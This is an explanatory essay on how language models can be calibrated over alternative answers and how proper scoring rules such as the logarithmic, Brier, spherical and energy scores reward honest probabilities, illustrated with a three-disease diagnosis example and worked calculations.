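# Calibrated uncertainty over alternative outputs in language models, and the role of scoring rules

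## What does it mean for a language model to be calibrated over several possible outputs?

A language model is a program that computes a probability for each way a text could continue, though its users normally see only one continuation. Probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so about 70% of the answers given a 70% probability are right. Weather forecasters have long used this idea to compare their stated chances of rain with how often it rains. It is less obvious which probability to compare with which frequency for a language model, because the model computes probabilities for fragments of words and its users care about answers.

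### Tokens, texts and answers

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text produced so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Aziz and Eikema, in *Harnessing LM Uncertainty for Decision Making*, illustrate this with the question "Who pushed Big Bird?" Their hypothetical model gives 0.15 to "it" as the first token, then 0.25 to "was", 0.2 to "Elmo" and 0.7 to a marker that ends the reply. The reply "It was Elmo" therefore has probability 0.15 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.00525, or about 0.5%.

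That probability can be tiny even when the model favours Elmo, because every extra token multiplies it by a number below one and the same answer has many wordings. In the same illustration, "Elmo did it" has probability 0.0060 and the bare "Elmo" has 0.0007. The three replies that name Elmo add up to about 0.012, against 0.0015 for "Oscar did it" and 0.0005 for "Grover, for sure". The sum shows how strongly the model favours Elmo.

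Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, turn this into a definition. A function sorts every possible reply into a meaning class, so that replies giving the same answer are grouped together however they are worded. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong to the same class. The probability of an answer is the total probability of all the texts in its class. Nobody can add up every possible text, so they estimate the total by drawing 50 replies to each question, reducing each reply to a short answer (often using another language model), and counting how often each answer appears.

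A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, texts and answers. These probabilities are the same when the whole reply to a multiple-choice question is one letter, but they differ on an open question, where good calibration over next tokens does not guarantee good calibration over answers.

Decoding is the procedure that turns the model's probabilities into the one text that a user reads. It may draw each token at random in proportion to its probability, take the most probable token at every step, or search for the mode, which is the single most probable text. Aziz and Eikema stress that the decoding algorithm chooses the reply, although the model appears to, because the model only supplies the probabilities. In their illustration, the mode is an empty reply with probability 0.0085, which suggests that the mode can be a poor representative of the other possible replies.

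### A patient with three possible diagnoses

Suppose a patient's symptoms fit three diseases, A, B and C. Among patients with exactly these symptoms, 50% have A, 30% B and 20% C. A model that sees only the symptoms can do no better than assign the three diagnoses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

A model may spread probability over several answers because only one is right and the evidence doesn't settle which, or because several are right at once. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) shows both cases in one consultation. A patient with fever and pain in the lower right abdomen may have appendicitis or a kidney stone, and the doctor cannot yet tell which. To find out, the doctor might order a blood count and a urinalysis, both of which are appropriate. The probabilities of the rival diagnoses have to sum to one, but "a blood count is appropriate" and "a urinalysis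 is appropriate" can each warrant a probability of 0.9.

Researchers distinguish epistemic uncertainty (from lack of knowledge) from aleatoric uncertainty (from the data or the question itself), but they apply the labels inconsistently. Puri and colleagues call the undecided diagnosis epistemic. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, class missing context as aleatoric, which would make the same diagnosis aleatoric. Either choice is defensible, because a blood test would remove the uncertainty but further training on symptoms alone would not. Wording complicates the distinction further, since a model can be sure of an answer and still phrase it in many ways, as *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) notes. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) concludes that the two-way split is too crude for language models. The labels matter less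 here than whether the answers exclude one another and whether more information would help. The usual measures of calibration do not separate the two kinds of uncertainty anyway, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out.

### Where to read the uncertainty

There are three ways to measure the probability a language model gives to each possible output. The first is to use its token probabilities, which is fairly direct for a short list of candidates. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), a study of step-by-step medical diagnosis, adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each candidate diagnosis and rescales the results so that the candidates sum to one. The second is to sample answers repeatedly, for example by asking the model about the same patient 50 times and counting how often it names diagnosis A. The third is to have the model write a probability next to its answer,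 as in "A, 90% sure".

Plain random sampling follows the model's own probabilities, so the counts give a noisy estimate of its distribution over answers. If answer A has probability 0.5, anything from 18 to 32 mentions in 50 samples would be unsurprising. Agreement among the samples also doesn't prove that an answer is correct. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a model can be perfectly consistent and systematically wrong if all its samples share a bias or lack the same piece of evidence.

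Stated confidence is less closely tied to the other measures, because the "90%" is itself generated text and nothing in the mechanism forces it to match the probability of A. But it is what users read, and it is easier to obtain. Sampling takes many runs, and token probabilities require access that, according to Aziz and Eikema, most commercial interfaces do not offer.

The text placed before an answer can change whether a model's token probabilities or its stated confidence appear better calibrated. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested this with five open models and four question-answering datasets. They kept each model's answer, its stated confidence and the judgment of whether the answer was right fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when measuring its token probabilities. They scored each answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities,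 which avoids penalizing long answers. The average score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, this change reversed which signal was better calibrated. Kim and Kang warn that such a score need not be a probability of being right, but a claim that one signal is better calibrated than the other still means little without the exact prompt.

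### Calibration, accuracy and sharpness

The standard definition of calibration comes from work on image and text classifiers. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives an example: if a model makes 100 predictions, each with confidence 0.8, we expect 80 to be right. In symbols, P(right | confidence = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1. This describes a collection of predictions, so we can't check calibration from a single answer, which is either right or wrong.

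Accuracy is the share of top answers that are right, and a model can have the highest possible accuracy but still be badly calibrated. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.95 for every patient with the symptoms above. It always names A and is right half the time, which is the best anyone can do from the symptoms alone, but its confidence is too high by 0.45. Guo and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in real networks. On a standard set of images in 100 categories, a 110-layer network was more accurate than an old 5-layer one, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the old network's confidence matched its accuracy.

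The opposite failure is to be calibrated but uninformative. Suppose the records of 100 of the patients also include a blood test. Of the 50 who test positive, 45 have A, 3 have B and 2 have C. Of the 50 who test negative, 5 have A, 27 have B and 18 have C. The totals are still 50, 30 and 20. A model that ignores the test and gives every patient probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 is therefore perfectly calibrated, but its predictions don't help distinguish one patient from another.

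| Model | Probabilities for A, B, C | Accuracy | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 for everyone | 50% | No |
| Ignores the blood test | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 for everyone | 50% | Yes |
| Uses the blood test | 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 if positive; 0.10, 0.54, 0.36 if negative | 72% | Yes |

The last two rows differ in sharpness, which is how concentrated a predicted distribution is. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, define sharpness as a property of the forecasts alone, whereas calibration depends on both forecasts and outcomes. Their "climatological" forecaster corresponds to the model that ignores the test. This forecaster issues the long-run distribution of the weather every day, regardless of current conditions, and passes a standard calibration check as well as the ideal forecaster does. They recommend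 making forecasts as sharp as possible *subject to* calibration. Without that condition, the overconfident model would rank first, because it is the sharpest of the three on average.

The definition that Guo and colleagues use covers only the top answer, so it can miss errors in the probabilities of the other outputs. A model that gave our original patients 0.5 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.4 for C would meet this definition because A occurs half the time, even though the model has B and C in the wrong order. Calibration over the whole distribution also requires the 0.1 and the 0.4 to match the frequencies of B and C. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* treats this stricter property as an operational requirement for clinical decision support.

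### Expected calibration error on ten predictions

The most common summary number is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (predictions in bin ÷ all predictions) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

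Take ten predictions, four with confidence 0.9, four with 0.6 and two with 0.4.

| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.06 + 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.12. Confidence was too high in the upper two bins and too low in the bottom one. Because the formula takes absolute values, errors in different bins do not cancel, but errors within the same bin can. If all ten predictions go into a single bin, average confidence is 0.68, accuracy is 0.60 and the ECE falls to 0.08, although the model has not changed. Ten predictions are also far too few to judge calibration, since a perfectly calibrated model would get at least one of four 0.9 predictions wrong about a third of the time.

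A worse problem is that a model attaching 0.6 to all ten answers would get a perfect ECE of zero, for the same reason that a model can be calibrated without using the blood test. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note this loophole and contrast ECE with proper scoring rules, which score each predicted probability against the outcome and give the best expected score to the true probabilities.

### Which models, and who needs the distribution

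A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, usually on a very large collection of documents. Given a question, it continues the text in whatever way its training data make probable. Post-training is all later training, including instruction tuning on example replies, training on people's preferences, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant and can change the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs.

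In more than 650 evaluations, Nakkiran and colleagues found that nearly all base models were well calibrated at the answer level when they answered without first reasoning step by step, while many post-trained models were overconfident. Most people use post-trained models, whose developers seldom publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results. They present this as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

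Whether the omission matters depends on the user. A doctor deciding on tests needs the whole distribution. Suppose missing a case of C does 100 units of harm, and a test that would reliably catch it has a burden of 5 units. The test is then worth ordering whenever the probability of C is above 0.05. The doctor orders it if a model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but not if a model gives them 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, although both models name A as the most likely disease.

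Software that passes doubtful cases to a person can get by with less. It needs one trustworthy number per case, the probability that the top answer is right. With a cut-off of 0.8, the overconfident model would send no patients to a human and get half of them wrong. (If the rule were instead to pass on the least certain tenth of cases, only the ranking would matter, and the numbers themselves could be badly off.)

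Many users don't need alternative outputs or calibrated probabilities. Someone who asks for the capital of France just wants "Paris", and a programmer who runs the code against thorough tests will soon learn whether it works. For these users, a model that assigns probability 0.95 to its best answer and one that assigns 0.5 to the same answer are equally useful.

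## What do proper scoring rules reward, and which can be computed for text?

Proper scoring rules compare the whole predicted distribution with the outcome, one case at a time, which closes the loophole that lets an uninformative model get a perfect expected calibration error. They come from weather forecasting. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) recounts how the meteorologist Glenn Brier looked in 1950 for a way to score probabilities that a dishonest forecaster could not game. The same rules now serve as training objectives for neural networks.

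### Definitions and two short proofs

A scoring rule takes a predicted distribution p and the outcome i that occurred, and returns a number S(p, i). Higher numbers are better in what follows. (Waghmare and Ziegel use the opposite sign, as does most of the recent literature, so it is worth checking which way a published score runs.) If the outcomes really follow a distribution q, the expected score of reporting p is

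S(p, q) = Σ qᵢ S(p, i).

The rule is proper if no report beats the truth, so that S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q. It is strictly proper if every report other than q does worse. Three strictly proper rules come up again and again:

- the logarithmic score, ln pᵢ
- the Brier score in its reward form, 2pᵢ − Σ pⱼ²
- the spherical score, pᵢ ÷ √(Σ pⱼ²)

The Brier score is usually written as the squared distance between the prediction and the outcome, where the outcome is coded as 1 for what happened and 0 for everything else. The reward form is one minus that squared distance.

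The proof for the logarithmic score needs only the fact that ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality at x = 1 and nowhere else. The gain from reporting p instead of the truth q is

Σ qᵢ ln pᵢ − Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ = Σ qᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) ≤ Σ qᵢ (pᵢ/qᵢ − 1) = Σ pᵢ − Σ qᵢ ≤ 0,

where the sums run over outcomes that can occur. The gain is zero only if every pᵢ equals qᵢ. For the Brier score, one takes the expectation and completes the square:

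2 Σ qᵢpᵢ − Σ pᵢ² = Σ qᵢ² − Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)².

The report p appears only in the last term, which is zero when p = q and lowers the score otherwise. The expected spherical score is the length of the vector q times the cosine of the angle between p and q. It is highest when p and q point in the same direction, which for probability vectors means they are equal.

Maximizing the average logarithmic score over a set of examples is maximum-likelihood training. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe a more general method: pick a strictly proper rule that suits the problem and choose the model parameters with the best average score. With enough data, this recovers the true distribution if the model can represent it. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*,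 point out that many neural networks were already trained this way. The usual cross-entropy loss is the negative of the logarithmic score, and the common practice of fitting class probabilities by squared error optimizes the Brier score.

### Five rewards for the same diagnosis

The patients in the previous section had disease A, B or C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The table gives the expected score of three possible reports under the three rules above and two others, the linear and zero-one rewards. The linear reward is the probability placed on the right answer. The zero-one reward is one point if the answer with the highest reported probability is right and zero otherwise, so its average is the accuracy.

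| Report for A, B, C | Logarithmic | Brier | Spherical | Linear | Zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (the truth) | −1.03 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | −1.26 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 1, 0, 0 | −∞ | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

To take one entry, the report (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) earns a Brier reward of 1.6 − 0.66 = 0.94 for a patient who has A and 0.2 − 0.66 = −0.46 for a patient who has B or C. Half the patients have A, so the average is 0.24. Reporting the true probabilities earns an average of 0.38. The difference of 0.14 is the squared distance between the two reports, consistent with the proof.

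The linear reward favors overconfidence. Reporting the true probabilities earns 0.38 in expectation, the overconfident report earns 0.45, and complete certainty in A earns 0.50. The expected reward, Σ qᵢpᵢ, is an average of the true probabilities weighted by the reported ones, so it is highest when the report puts all its weight on the most likely output. The Brier score doubles the linear reward and subtracts Σ pⱼ², which grows as the report becomes more concentrated. With this subtraction, reporting the true probabilities maximizes the expected score.

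A developer can easily use the linear reward without noticing. If a model samples one answer from its own distribution and gets a point when the answer is right, its expected score is Σ qᵢpᵢ. This correctness reward is therefore also highest when the model always gives the mode.

Accuracy is proper because no report has a higher expected score than the true distribution, but it isn't strictly proper because other reports can match that score. All three reports rank A first, so each has an expected accuracy of 0.50.

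Gneiting and Raftery list other rewards that look sensible but are improper. One of them, for numerical predictions, adds the squared error of the predicted mean to the predicted variance and treats a low total as good. A forecaster who knows the true distribution does best under this rule by reporting a single number instead. Skill scores, which rescale a score so that a reference forecast gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1, are generally improper even if the original score was proper. With the Brier skill score, the advantage of misreporting fades as the number of independent forecasts grows.

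### Every proper score comes from a convex function

There are infinitely many proper scoring rules, and one theorem describes nearly all of them. John McCarthy, better known for the programming language Lisp, found a version in 1956 and the statistician Leonard Savage another in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery gave it a rigorous and more general form. For a finite list of outcomes, and apart from some technicalities about infinite values, a rule is proper if and only if

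S(p, i) = G(p) − Σ G′ⱼ(p) pⱼ + G′ᵢ(p)

for some convex function G, where G′ⱼ is its slope in the direction of outcome j. The rule is strictly proper if and only if G is strictly convex, meaning that its graph has no straight stretches.

The graph of G is like a bowl above the set of all possible distributions. Reporting p selects the flat plane that touches the bowl at p, and the score for outcome i is the height of this plane over the corner where i is certain. Averaging these scores with the true probabilities q gives the expected score, which is the plane's height over q. Because a convex bowl never dips below a plane that touches it, this height is at most G(q), and reporting q achieves G(q). So G(q) is the expected score for reporting the truth, and the gap between the bowl and the plane at q is the expected score lost by reporting p instead.

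For the Brier reward, G is Σ pⱼ². For the spherical score it is the square root of that sum, and for the logarithmic score it is Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ, the negative of the entropy. The gap for the logarithmic score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and it is 0.23 for the overconfident report in the table. For the zero-one reward, G is the largest of the probabilities. Its graph is made of flat pieces, and all reports on the same piece earn the same reward, so accuracy doesn't distinguish 0.5 from 0.8.

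### A better score need not mean better calibration

Strict propriety guarantees calibration at the optimum, where the report equals the truth. It guarantees much less on the way there, because a proper score measures two things at once. Waghmare and Ziegel give the decomposition that meteorologists use. With the sign set so that higher is better, it reads

expected score = baseline + discrimination − miscalibration.

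The baseline is the expected score of reporting the overall frequencies for every case. Miscalibration is the average gap between each forecast and the outcome frequencies that follow it. Discrimination, or informativeness, measures how far those frequencies differ from the overall ones. It depends on how well the forecasts separate cases, regardless of the probabilities they assign.

The blood test from the previous section shows how the parts trade off. We can add a fourth model to the three in that section, one that uses the test but exaggerates. After a positive result, it gives probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 instead of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. After a negative one, it gives 0.02, 0.78 and 0.20 instead of 0.10, 0.54 and 0.36.

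| Model | Baseline | Discrimination | Miscalibration | Expected Brier reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 for everyone | 0.38 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Ignores the test | 0.38 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Uses the test and exaggerates | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Uses the test correctly | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.62 |

The exaggerating model is miscalibrated. When it gives B a probability of 0.78, B occurs 54% of the time, and the expected calibration error of its top answers is 0.16. The model that ignores the test has an error of zero. Yet the exaggerating model has a much better Brier score (0.57 against 0.38) and a better logarithmic score (−0.79 against −1.03). I would not call this a defect, since most doctors would also prefer the exaggerating model. But an improved Brier or logarithmic score is not, by itself, evidence of improved calibration. To support a claim about calibration,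 a paper needs to report the miscalibration term, or some other direct measure, separately.

The first row also shows why discrimination differs from sharpness. That model's forecasts are very concentrated, but they don't distinguish one person from another.

### Proper scores can disagree

Under every strictly proper score, the true distribution has the best expected score. Two such scores can still rank a pair of wrong reports differently, and Waghmare and Ziegel note that this difference can persist even with infinite data. If the true probabilities of A, B and C are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the report (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) is overconfident about A, while (0.5, 0.49, 0.01) is right about A but nearly rules out C. The second report has a better expected Brier reward than the first (0.31 against 0.24) but a worse expected logarithmic score (−1.48 against −1.26).

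Which ranking is more useful depends on how someone will use the probabilities. The doctor in the previous section ordered a test for C whenever its probability exceeded 0.05. The doctor would order the test given the first report but skip it given the second, although one patient in five has C. The logarithmic score's ranking is more useful for this decision, but the Brier ranking would be more useful if the decision depended on whether the probability of A was above 0.7.

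Gneiting and Raftery give an exact version of this point for yes/no events, taken from Mark Schervish's 1989 work. A proper score amounts to a weighted sum of the losses of many decision makers, each of whom acts when the probability passes a different threshold, and the choice of score sets the weights. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score weights a threshold t by 1 ÷ (t(1 − t)), which is 4 at a threshold of 0.5 and about 21 at 0.05, so it suits decisions that depend on small probabilities, such as whether to rule out a dangerous disease.

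### Why text favours the logarithmic score

The logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to the outcome that happened. If the patient has A, the score is ln 0.5 however the other 0.5 was divided between B and C. Statisticians call such a rule local. The Brier and spherical scores are not local when there are three or more outcomes.

Emir Shuford, Arthur Albert and Edward Massengill proved in 1966 that no other proper rule is local, and José Bernardo proved a version for continuous quantities in 1979. Suppose the score is a smooth function s(pᵢ). For the truth to be the best report, moving a little probability from one outcome to another must not change the expected score at p = q. This requires qᵢ s′(qᵢ) to be the same for every outcome i. With three or more outcomes, two of the probabilities can take any positive values x and y that add up to less than one, so x s′(x) = y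 s′(y) for all such pairs. Then x s′(x) is constant, which means s(x) = a ln x + b. (A constant that depends on the outcome may be added too, since it doesn't affect which report is best.) The argument fails with two outcomes because x and y must add up to exactly one. Every rule is local in that case, since the probability of "yes" determines the probability of "no". McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, shows that the theorem holds even without the assumption of smoothness.

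Locality matters little for a choice among three diseases, but for text it determines which scores a computer can calculate. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) gives the number of possible texts as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the maximum length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens. The Brier and spherical scores both contain Σ pⱼ², a sum over every possible text. The logarithmic score needs only the probability of the text that occurred, which a language model already computes. For "It was Elmo", the reply from the previous section, the score is the sum of the logarithms of its four token probabilities, −5.25.

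One way around the obstacle is to apply a Brier or spherical score to each next-token distribution separately, so that the sum has only one term per token in the vocabulary. Shao and colleagues trained language models this way, with results described in a later section.

Locality helps with texts more than with answers. An answer such as "Elmo" has too many wordings to add up all their probabilities, so its logarithmic score can't be computed exactly, just as a Brier score over texts can't. Estimating the total from samples doesn't solve the problem, because an answer with probability 0.02 will be missing from 50 samples about 36% of the time. Its estimated probability is then zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

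### The case against the logarithmic score, and for it

That infinity is the main complaint about the logarithmic score in general. The score has no lower bound, and it reacts strongly to small changes in small probabilities. Suppose an event has a true chance of one in a million and a forecaster reports zero. The expected Brier reward is only two trillionths below the optimum, but the expected logarithmic score is minus infinity. If the event happens even once, the forecaster's average logarithmic score is also minus infinity, however good the other forecasts were.

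Shao and colleagues trace this criticism to the economist Reinhard Selten. Selten (1998) showed in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule* that only the Brier score, up to a change of scale, has four desirable properties. One of them is symmetry, which requires that reporting p when the truth is q lowers the expected score by as much as reporting q when the truth is p. The logarithmic score is not symmetric. Reporting (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) when the truth is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) lowers the expected logarithmic score by 0.23, while the reverse mistake lowers it by 0.20.

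I find the symmetry requirement less compelling than the objection to infinite penalties. Suppose a disease has a true probability of 0.1 and a model reports 0.001. The expected logarithmic penalty for this error is 0.37, but it is only 0.10 if the model reports 0.1 when the truth is 0.001. The Brier score penalizes the two errors equally, even though underestimating the risk is worse for a patient who has the disease.

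The logarithmic score's infinite penalty for an outcome given zero probability is also less of a problem for language models than for people. A language model's final step usually gives every token a positive probability, so the score of a text stays finite, though it can be very low. A few badly predicted tokens can still dominate an average, and if those tokens are errors in the data, training pushes the model to assign them more probability.

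*Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) gives the fullest defence of the logarithmic score among these works. Bickel's main argument is that a score that isn't local can rank forecasters in an order that is hard to justify. For example, on a question with four possible answers, one student gives the right answer a probability of 0.60 and puts the other 0.40 on a single wrong answer. Another gives the right answer 0.55 and divides the rest equally among the three wrong ones. The second student gets the better Brier reward, 0.73 against 0.68, despite giving the right answer less probability.

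Bickel checked how often this happens using five years of midterm exams at Stanford, in which 1,030 students assigned probabilities to four answers on each of 15 questions. The exams used the logarithmic score, and he recomputed the results under the Brier and spherical scores. The ranking of students by total exam score barely changed, with rank correlations with the logarithmic score of 0.991 for Brier and 0.992 for spherical. But reversals of this kind occurred on every question in every year, and on one question the largest would have involved 28% of the class under the Brier score and 31% under the spherical score. The students had prepared for a logarithmic score, so they might have answered differently under another rule.

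The rank correlations matter more for comparing models over thousands of questions, and they suggest that the choice of rule seldom changes the overall order. Bickel's complaint about fairness is strongest when a single score has consequences for a person. It also assumes that the division of probability among wrong answers shouldn't count. Bernardo explicitly made the same assumption, saying that only the probability near the true value matters when judging a scientist's conclusions. Gneiting and Raftery call this debatable and point to atmospheric scientists, who want a forecast of 19 degrees to get some credit when the temperature turns out to be 20. A later section on ordered and numerical outputs covers scores that are sensitive to distance in this way.

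Another of Bickel's arguments carries over to language models without difficulty. The difference between two models' total logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the quantity that Bayesian statistics uses to decide how far the data favour one model over the other. No other proper score has this property. (He also finds that risk-averse people usually distort their reports least under the logarithmic score, but a program trained to maximize an average has no aversion to risk.)

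### Scores that need only samples

Some proper scores require no probabilities at all, just the ability to draw outputs from the model. The best known is the energy score. Let y be the true outcome and let x₁ and x₂ be two independent draws from the model, all of them numbers or vectors. For an exponent α between 0 and 2, the score is the expected value of

|x₁ − x₂|^α − |x₁ − y|^α − |x₂ − y|^α.

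The two subtracted terms reward draws close to the truth. The first term rewards draws that differ from each other, and without it the model would score best by always producing one central guess. Because the score is an expected value, a single pair of draws gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of it.

Suppose the outcome is 0 or 10 with equal chance, and take α = 1. A model that draws 0 or 10 with equal chance is on average 5 away from the outcome, and its draws are on average 5 apart, so its expected score is 5 − 5 − 5 = −5. A model that always says 5 is also 5 away from the outcome, but its draws never differ, so it scores 0 − 5 − 5 = −10. The energy score is correctly higher for the spread-out model, although both are equally far from the outcome on average. At α = 2, both models score −50 because the score depends only on the mean of the predicted distribution, so it is still proper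 but no longer strictly proper.

Shao, Meng and Zhou (2025), in *Continuous Visual Autoregressive Generation via Score Maximization*, used the energy score to train image generators that produce pieces of an image as lists of real numbers. Such outputs have no finite vocabulary and their likelihood is often intractable, but the energy score can be estimated from two samples, which take little compute to draw. Setting the weight of the score's diversity term slightly below one in a short final phase of training improved the images. A weight above one would let the model raise its score without limit by spreading its samples further apart.

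There is no obvious way to subtract one text from another, so an energy score for text needs a distance between texts. Gneiting and Raftery prove that a family of distances gives proper scores, and Waghmare and Ziegel show that one can build such a distance by representing each output as a vector. The score is strictly proper only if the vectors preserve every difference between distributions. If two texts have the same vector, the score cannot penalize a model for putting probability on the wrong one.

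This limitation is useful when the texts are different wordings of the same answer. Suppose the distance is 0 if two replies give the same answer and 1 if they don't. The expected score is then 2pᵢ − Σ pⱼ² − 1, where each p is the probability of an answer rather than of a particular wording. This is the Brier reward minus one, and estimating it takes two sampled replies and a judgment of which answers match. If the patient has A, a model that draws A at least once scores 0. Two different wrong diagnoses score −1, and the same wrong diagnosis twice scores −2. Over many draws, a model that gives A, B and C their true probabilities averages −0.38 on a patient with A, which matches the formula.

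The same method is of little use for whole texts, because two long replies almost never match word for word. If the distance is 0 for identical texts and 1 otherwise, nearly every pair of draws would get the same score, whatever the model had learned.

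## Does maximum-likelihood training mislead?

Developers train base language models by maximizing the logarithmic score, the one strictly proper score that a model can easily compute for a whole text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) lists this objective among the proposed causes of models' false statements.

### The case for maximum likelihood

Suppose a developer has records of patients who each have disease A, B or C, and wants the probabilities with the best average logarithmic score on those records. This average has the same form as the expected score, with observed shares in place of true probabilities, so by the proof in the previous section, the best probabilities are the observed shares. The share of patients with A will typically be within about 5 percentage points of the true 50% if there are 100 patients, and within half a point if there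 are 10,000. The fitted probabilities therefore approach the true ones as records accumulate, a property statisticians call consistency.

One set of parameters determines all of a language model's probabilities, instead of separate counts for each prompt, but the argument still works. For any setting of the parameters, the average score over the training texts approaches the expected score as the number of texts grows, and the expected score is highest where the model's distribution matches the true one. This also holds when the model is trained on one token at a time, because the score of a text is the sum of the scores of its tokens and, as Kalai and Vempala point out, next-token probabilities can express any distribution over texts.

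The argument depends on the assumptions that the model can represent the true distribution, that there is enough data, and that training finds the best parameters. The "true" distribution here is only the distribution of the training text. If 30% of the pages that answer some question repeat a popular misconception, a model scores best by giving the misconception a probability of 0.3. For a related reason, Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised if base models were miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

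### When the model cannot fit the data

Suppose recovery from an operation takes about 5 days without complications and about 15 days with them, and half the patients have complications. Within each group, the times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one day. A developer who doesn't know about the two groups fits a single bell curve to all the recovery times.

The maximum-likelihood curve has a mean of 10 days and a standard deviation of 5.1. It peaks at 10 days and assigns a 30% probability to recovery between 8 and 12 days, although only about one patient in 740 recovers in that period. A narrow curve that fits the 5-day group perfectly would score far worse, averaging −26.4 against −3.0, because patients who take 15 days lie ten standard deviations from its centre. The logarithmic score penalizes a model heavily for assigning almost no probability to something that happens,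 and much less for assigning some probability to things that don't.

Other strictly proper scores lead to a different trade-off. Suppose 60% of the texts in a collection name San Francisco and 40% name New York, and a crude model must choose the first and second words of the city's name independently. The table shows the best distribution this model can reach under each score.

| | San Francisco | New York | "San York" or "New Francisco" |
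|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Best fit, logarithmic | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Best fit, Brier | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| Best fit, spherical | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

All three scores would recover the true distribution if the model could represent it. When it can't, the logarithmic score keeps both cities but puts almost half the probability on places that don't exist. The spherical score eliminates the invented places, but it also eliminates New York. Neither fit is calibrated, but someone who wants every name to be real would prefer the spherical one, while someone who needs to know that New York is possible would prefer the logarithmic one.

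Modern language models don't have this defect, because they predict each word from the earlier ones and can learn that "Francisco" follows "San". Trigram models, an older kind that predicts each token from the previous two, came closer to having it. Kalai and Vempala observe that trigram models are naturally calibrated over next tokens yet mostly generate gibberish. Modern models are more likely to be limited by capacity, which Kalai and Vempala suggest as one explanation for invented references to books and articles, since the parameters have to store much besides titles. A model that hasn't stored who wrote what will get a better logarithmic score by spreading probability over many plausible author-title pairings than by concentrating it on one.

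### When there are too few data

Consistency means that the estimates converge to the true probabilities as the amount of data grows without limit, so it doesn't guarantee good estimates from a small sample. If a developer has records of only three patients and all three have A, the maximum-likelihood estimate is 1 for A and 0 for B and C. If a fourth patient has B, the log score for that patient is minus infinity.

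Maximum likelihood uses only the set of frequencies that best explains the records, although many others explain them nearly as well. Bayesian averaging weights every possible set by its plausibility given the data and averages their predictions. If all sets were equally plausible beforehand, this amounts to adding one to each count, which gives 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6 for the three diseases. With 100 patients split 50, 30 and 20, the same method gives 0.495, 0.301 and 0.204, almost the same as the maximum-likelihood values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

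A single fitted value also doesn't show how much evidence supports it, since an estimate of 0.5 could come from two patients or 2,000. This doesn't affect a bet on the next patient, which depends only on the averaged probability, but it does affect predictions about several patients together. If every frequency of A between 0 and 1 is equally plausible, the next patient has A with probability 1/2, and the next two both have it with probability 1/3. A model with one fitted frequency of 0.5 would give a probability of 1/4 that both have it.

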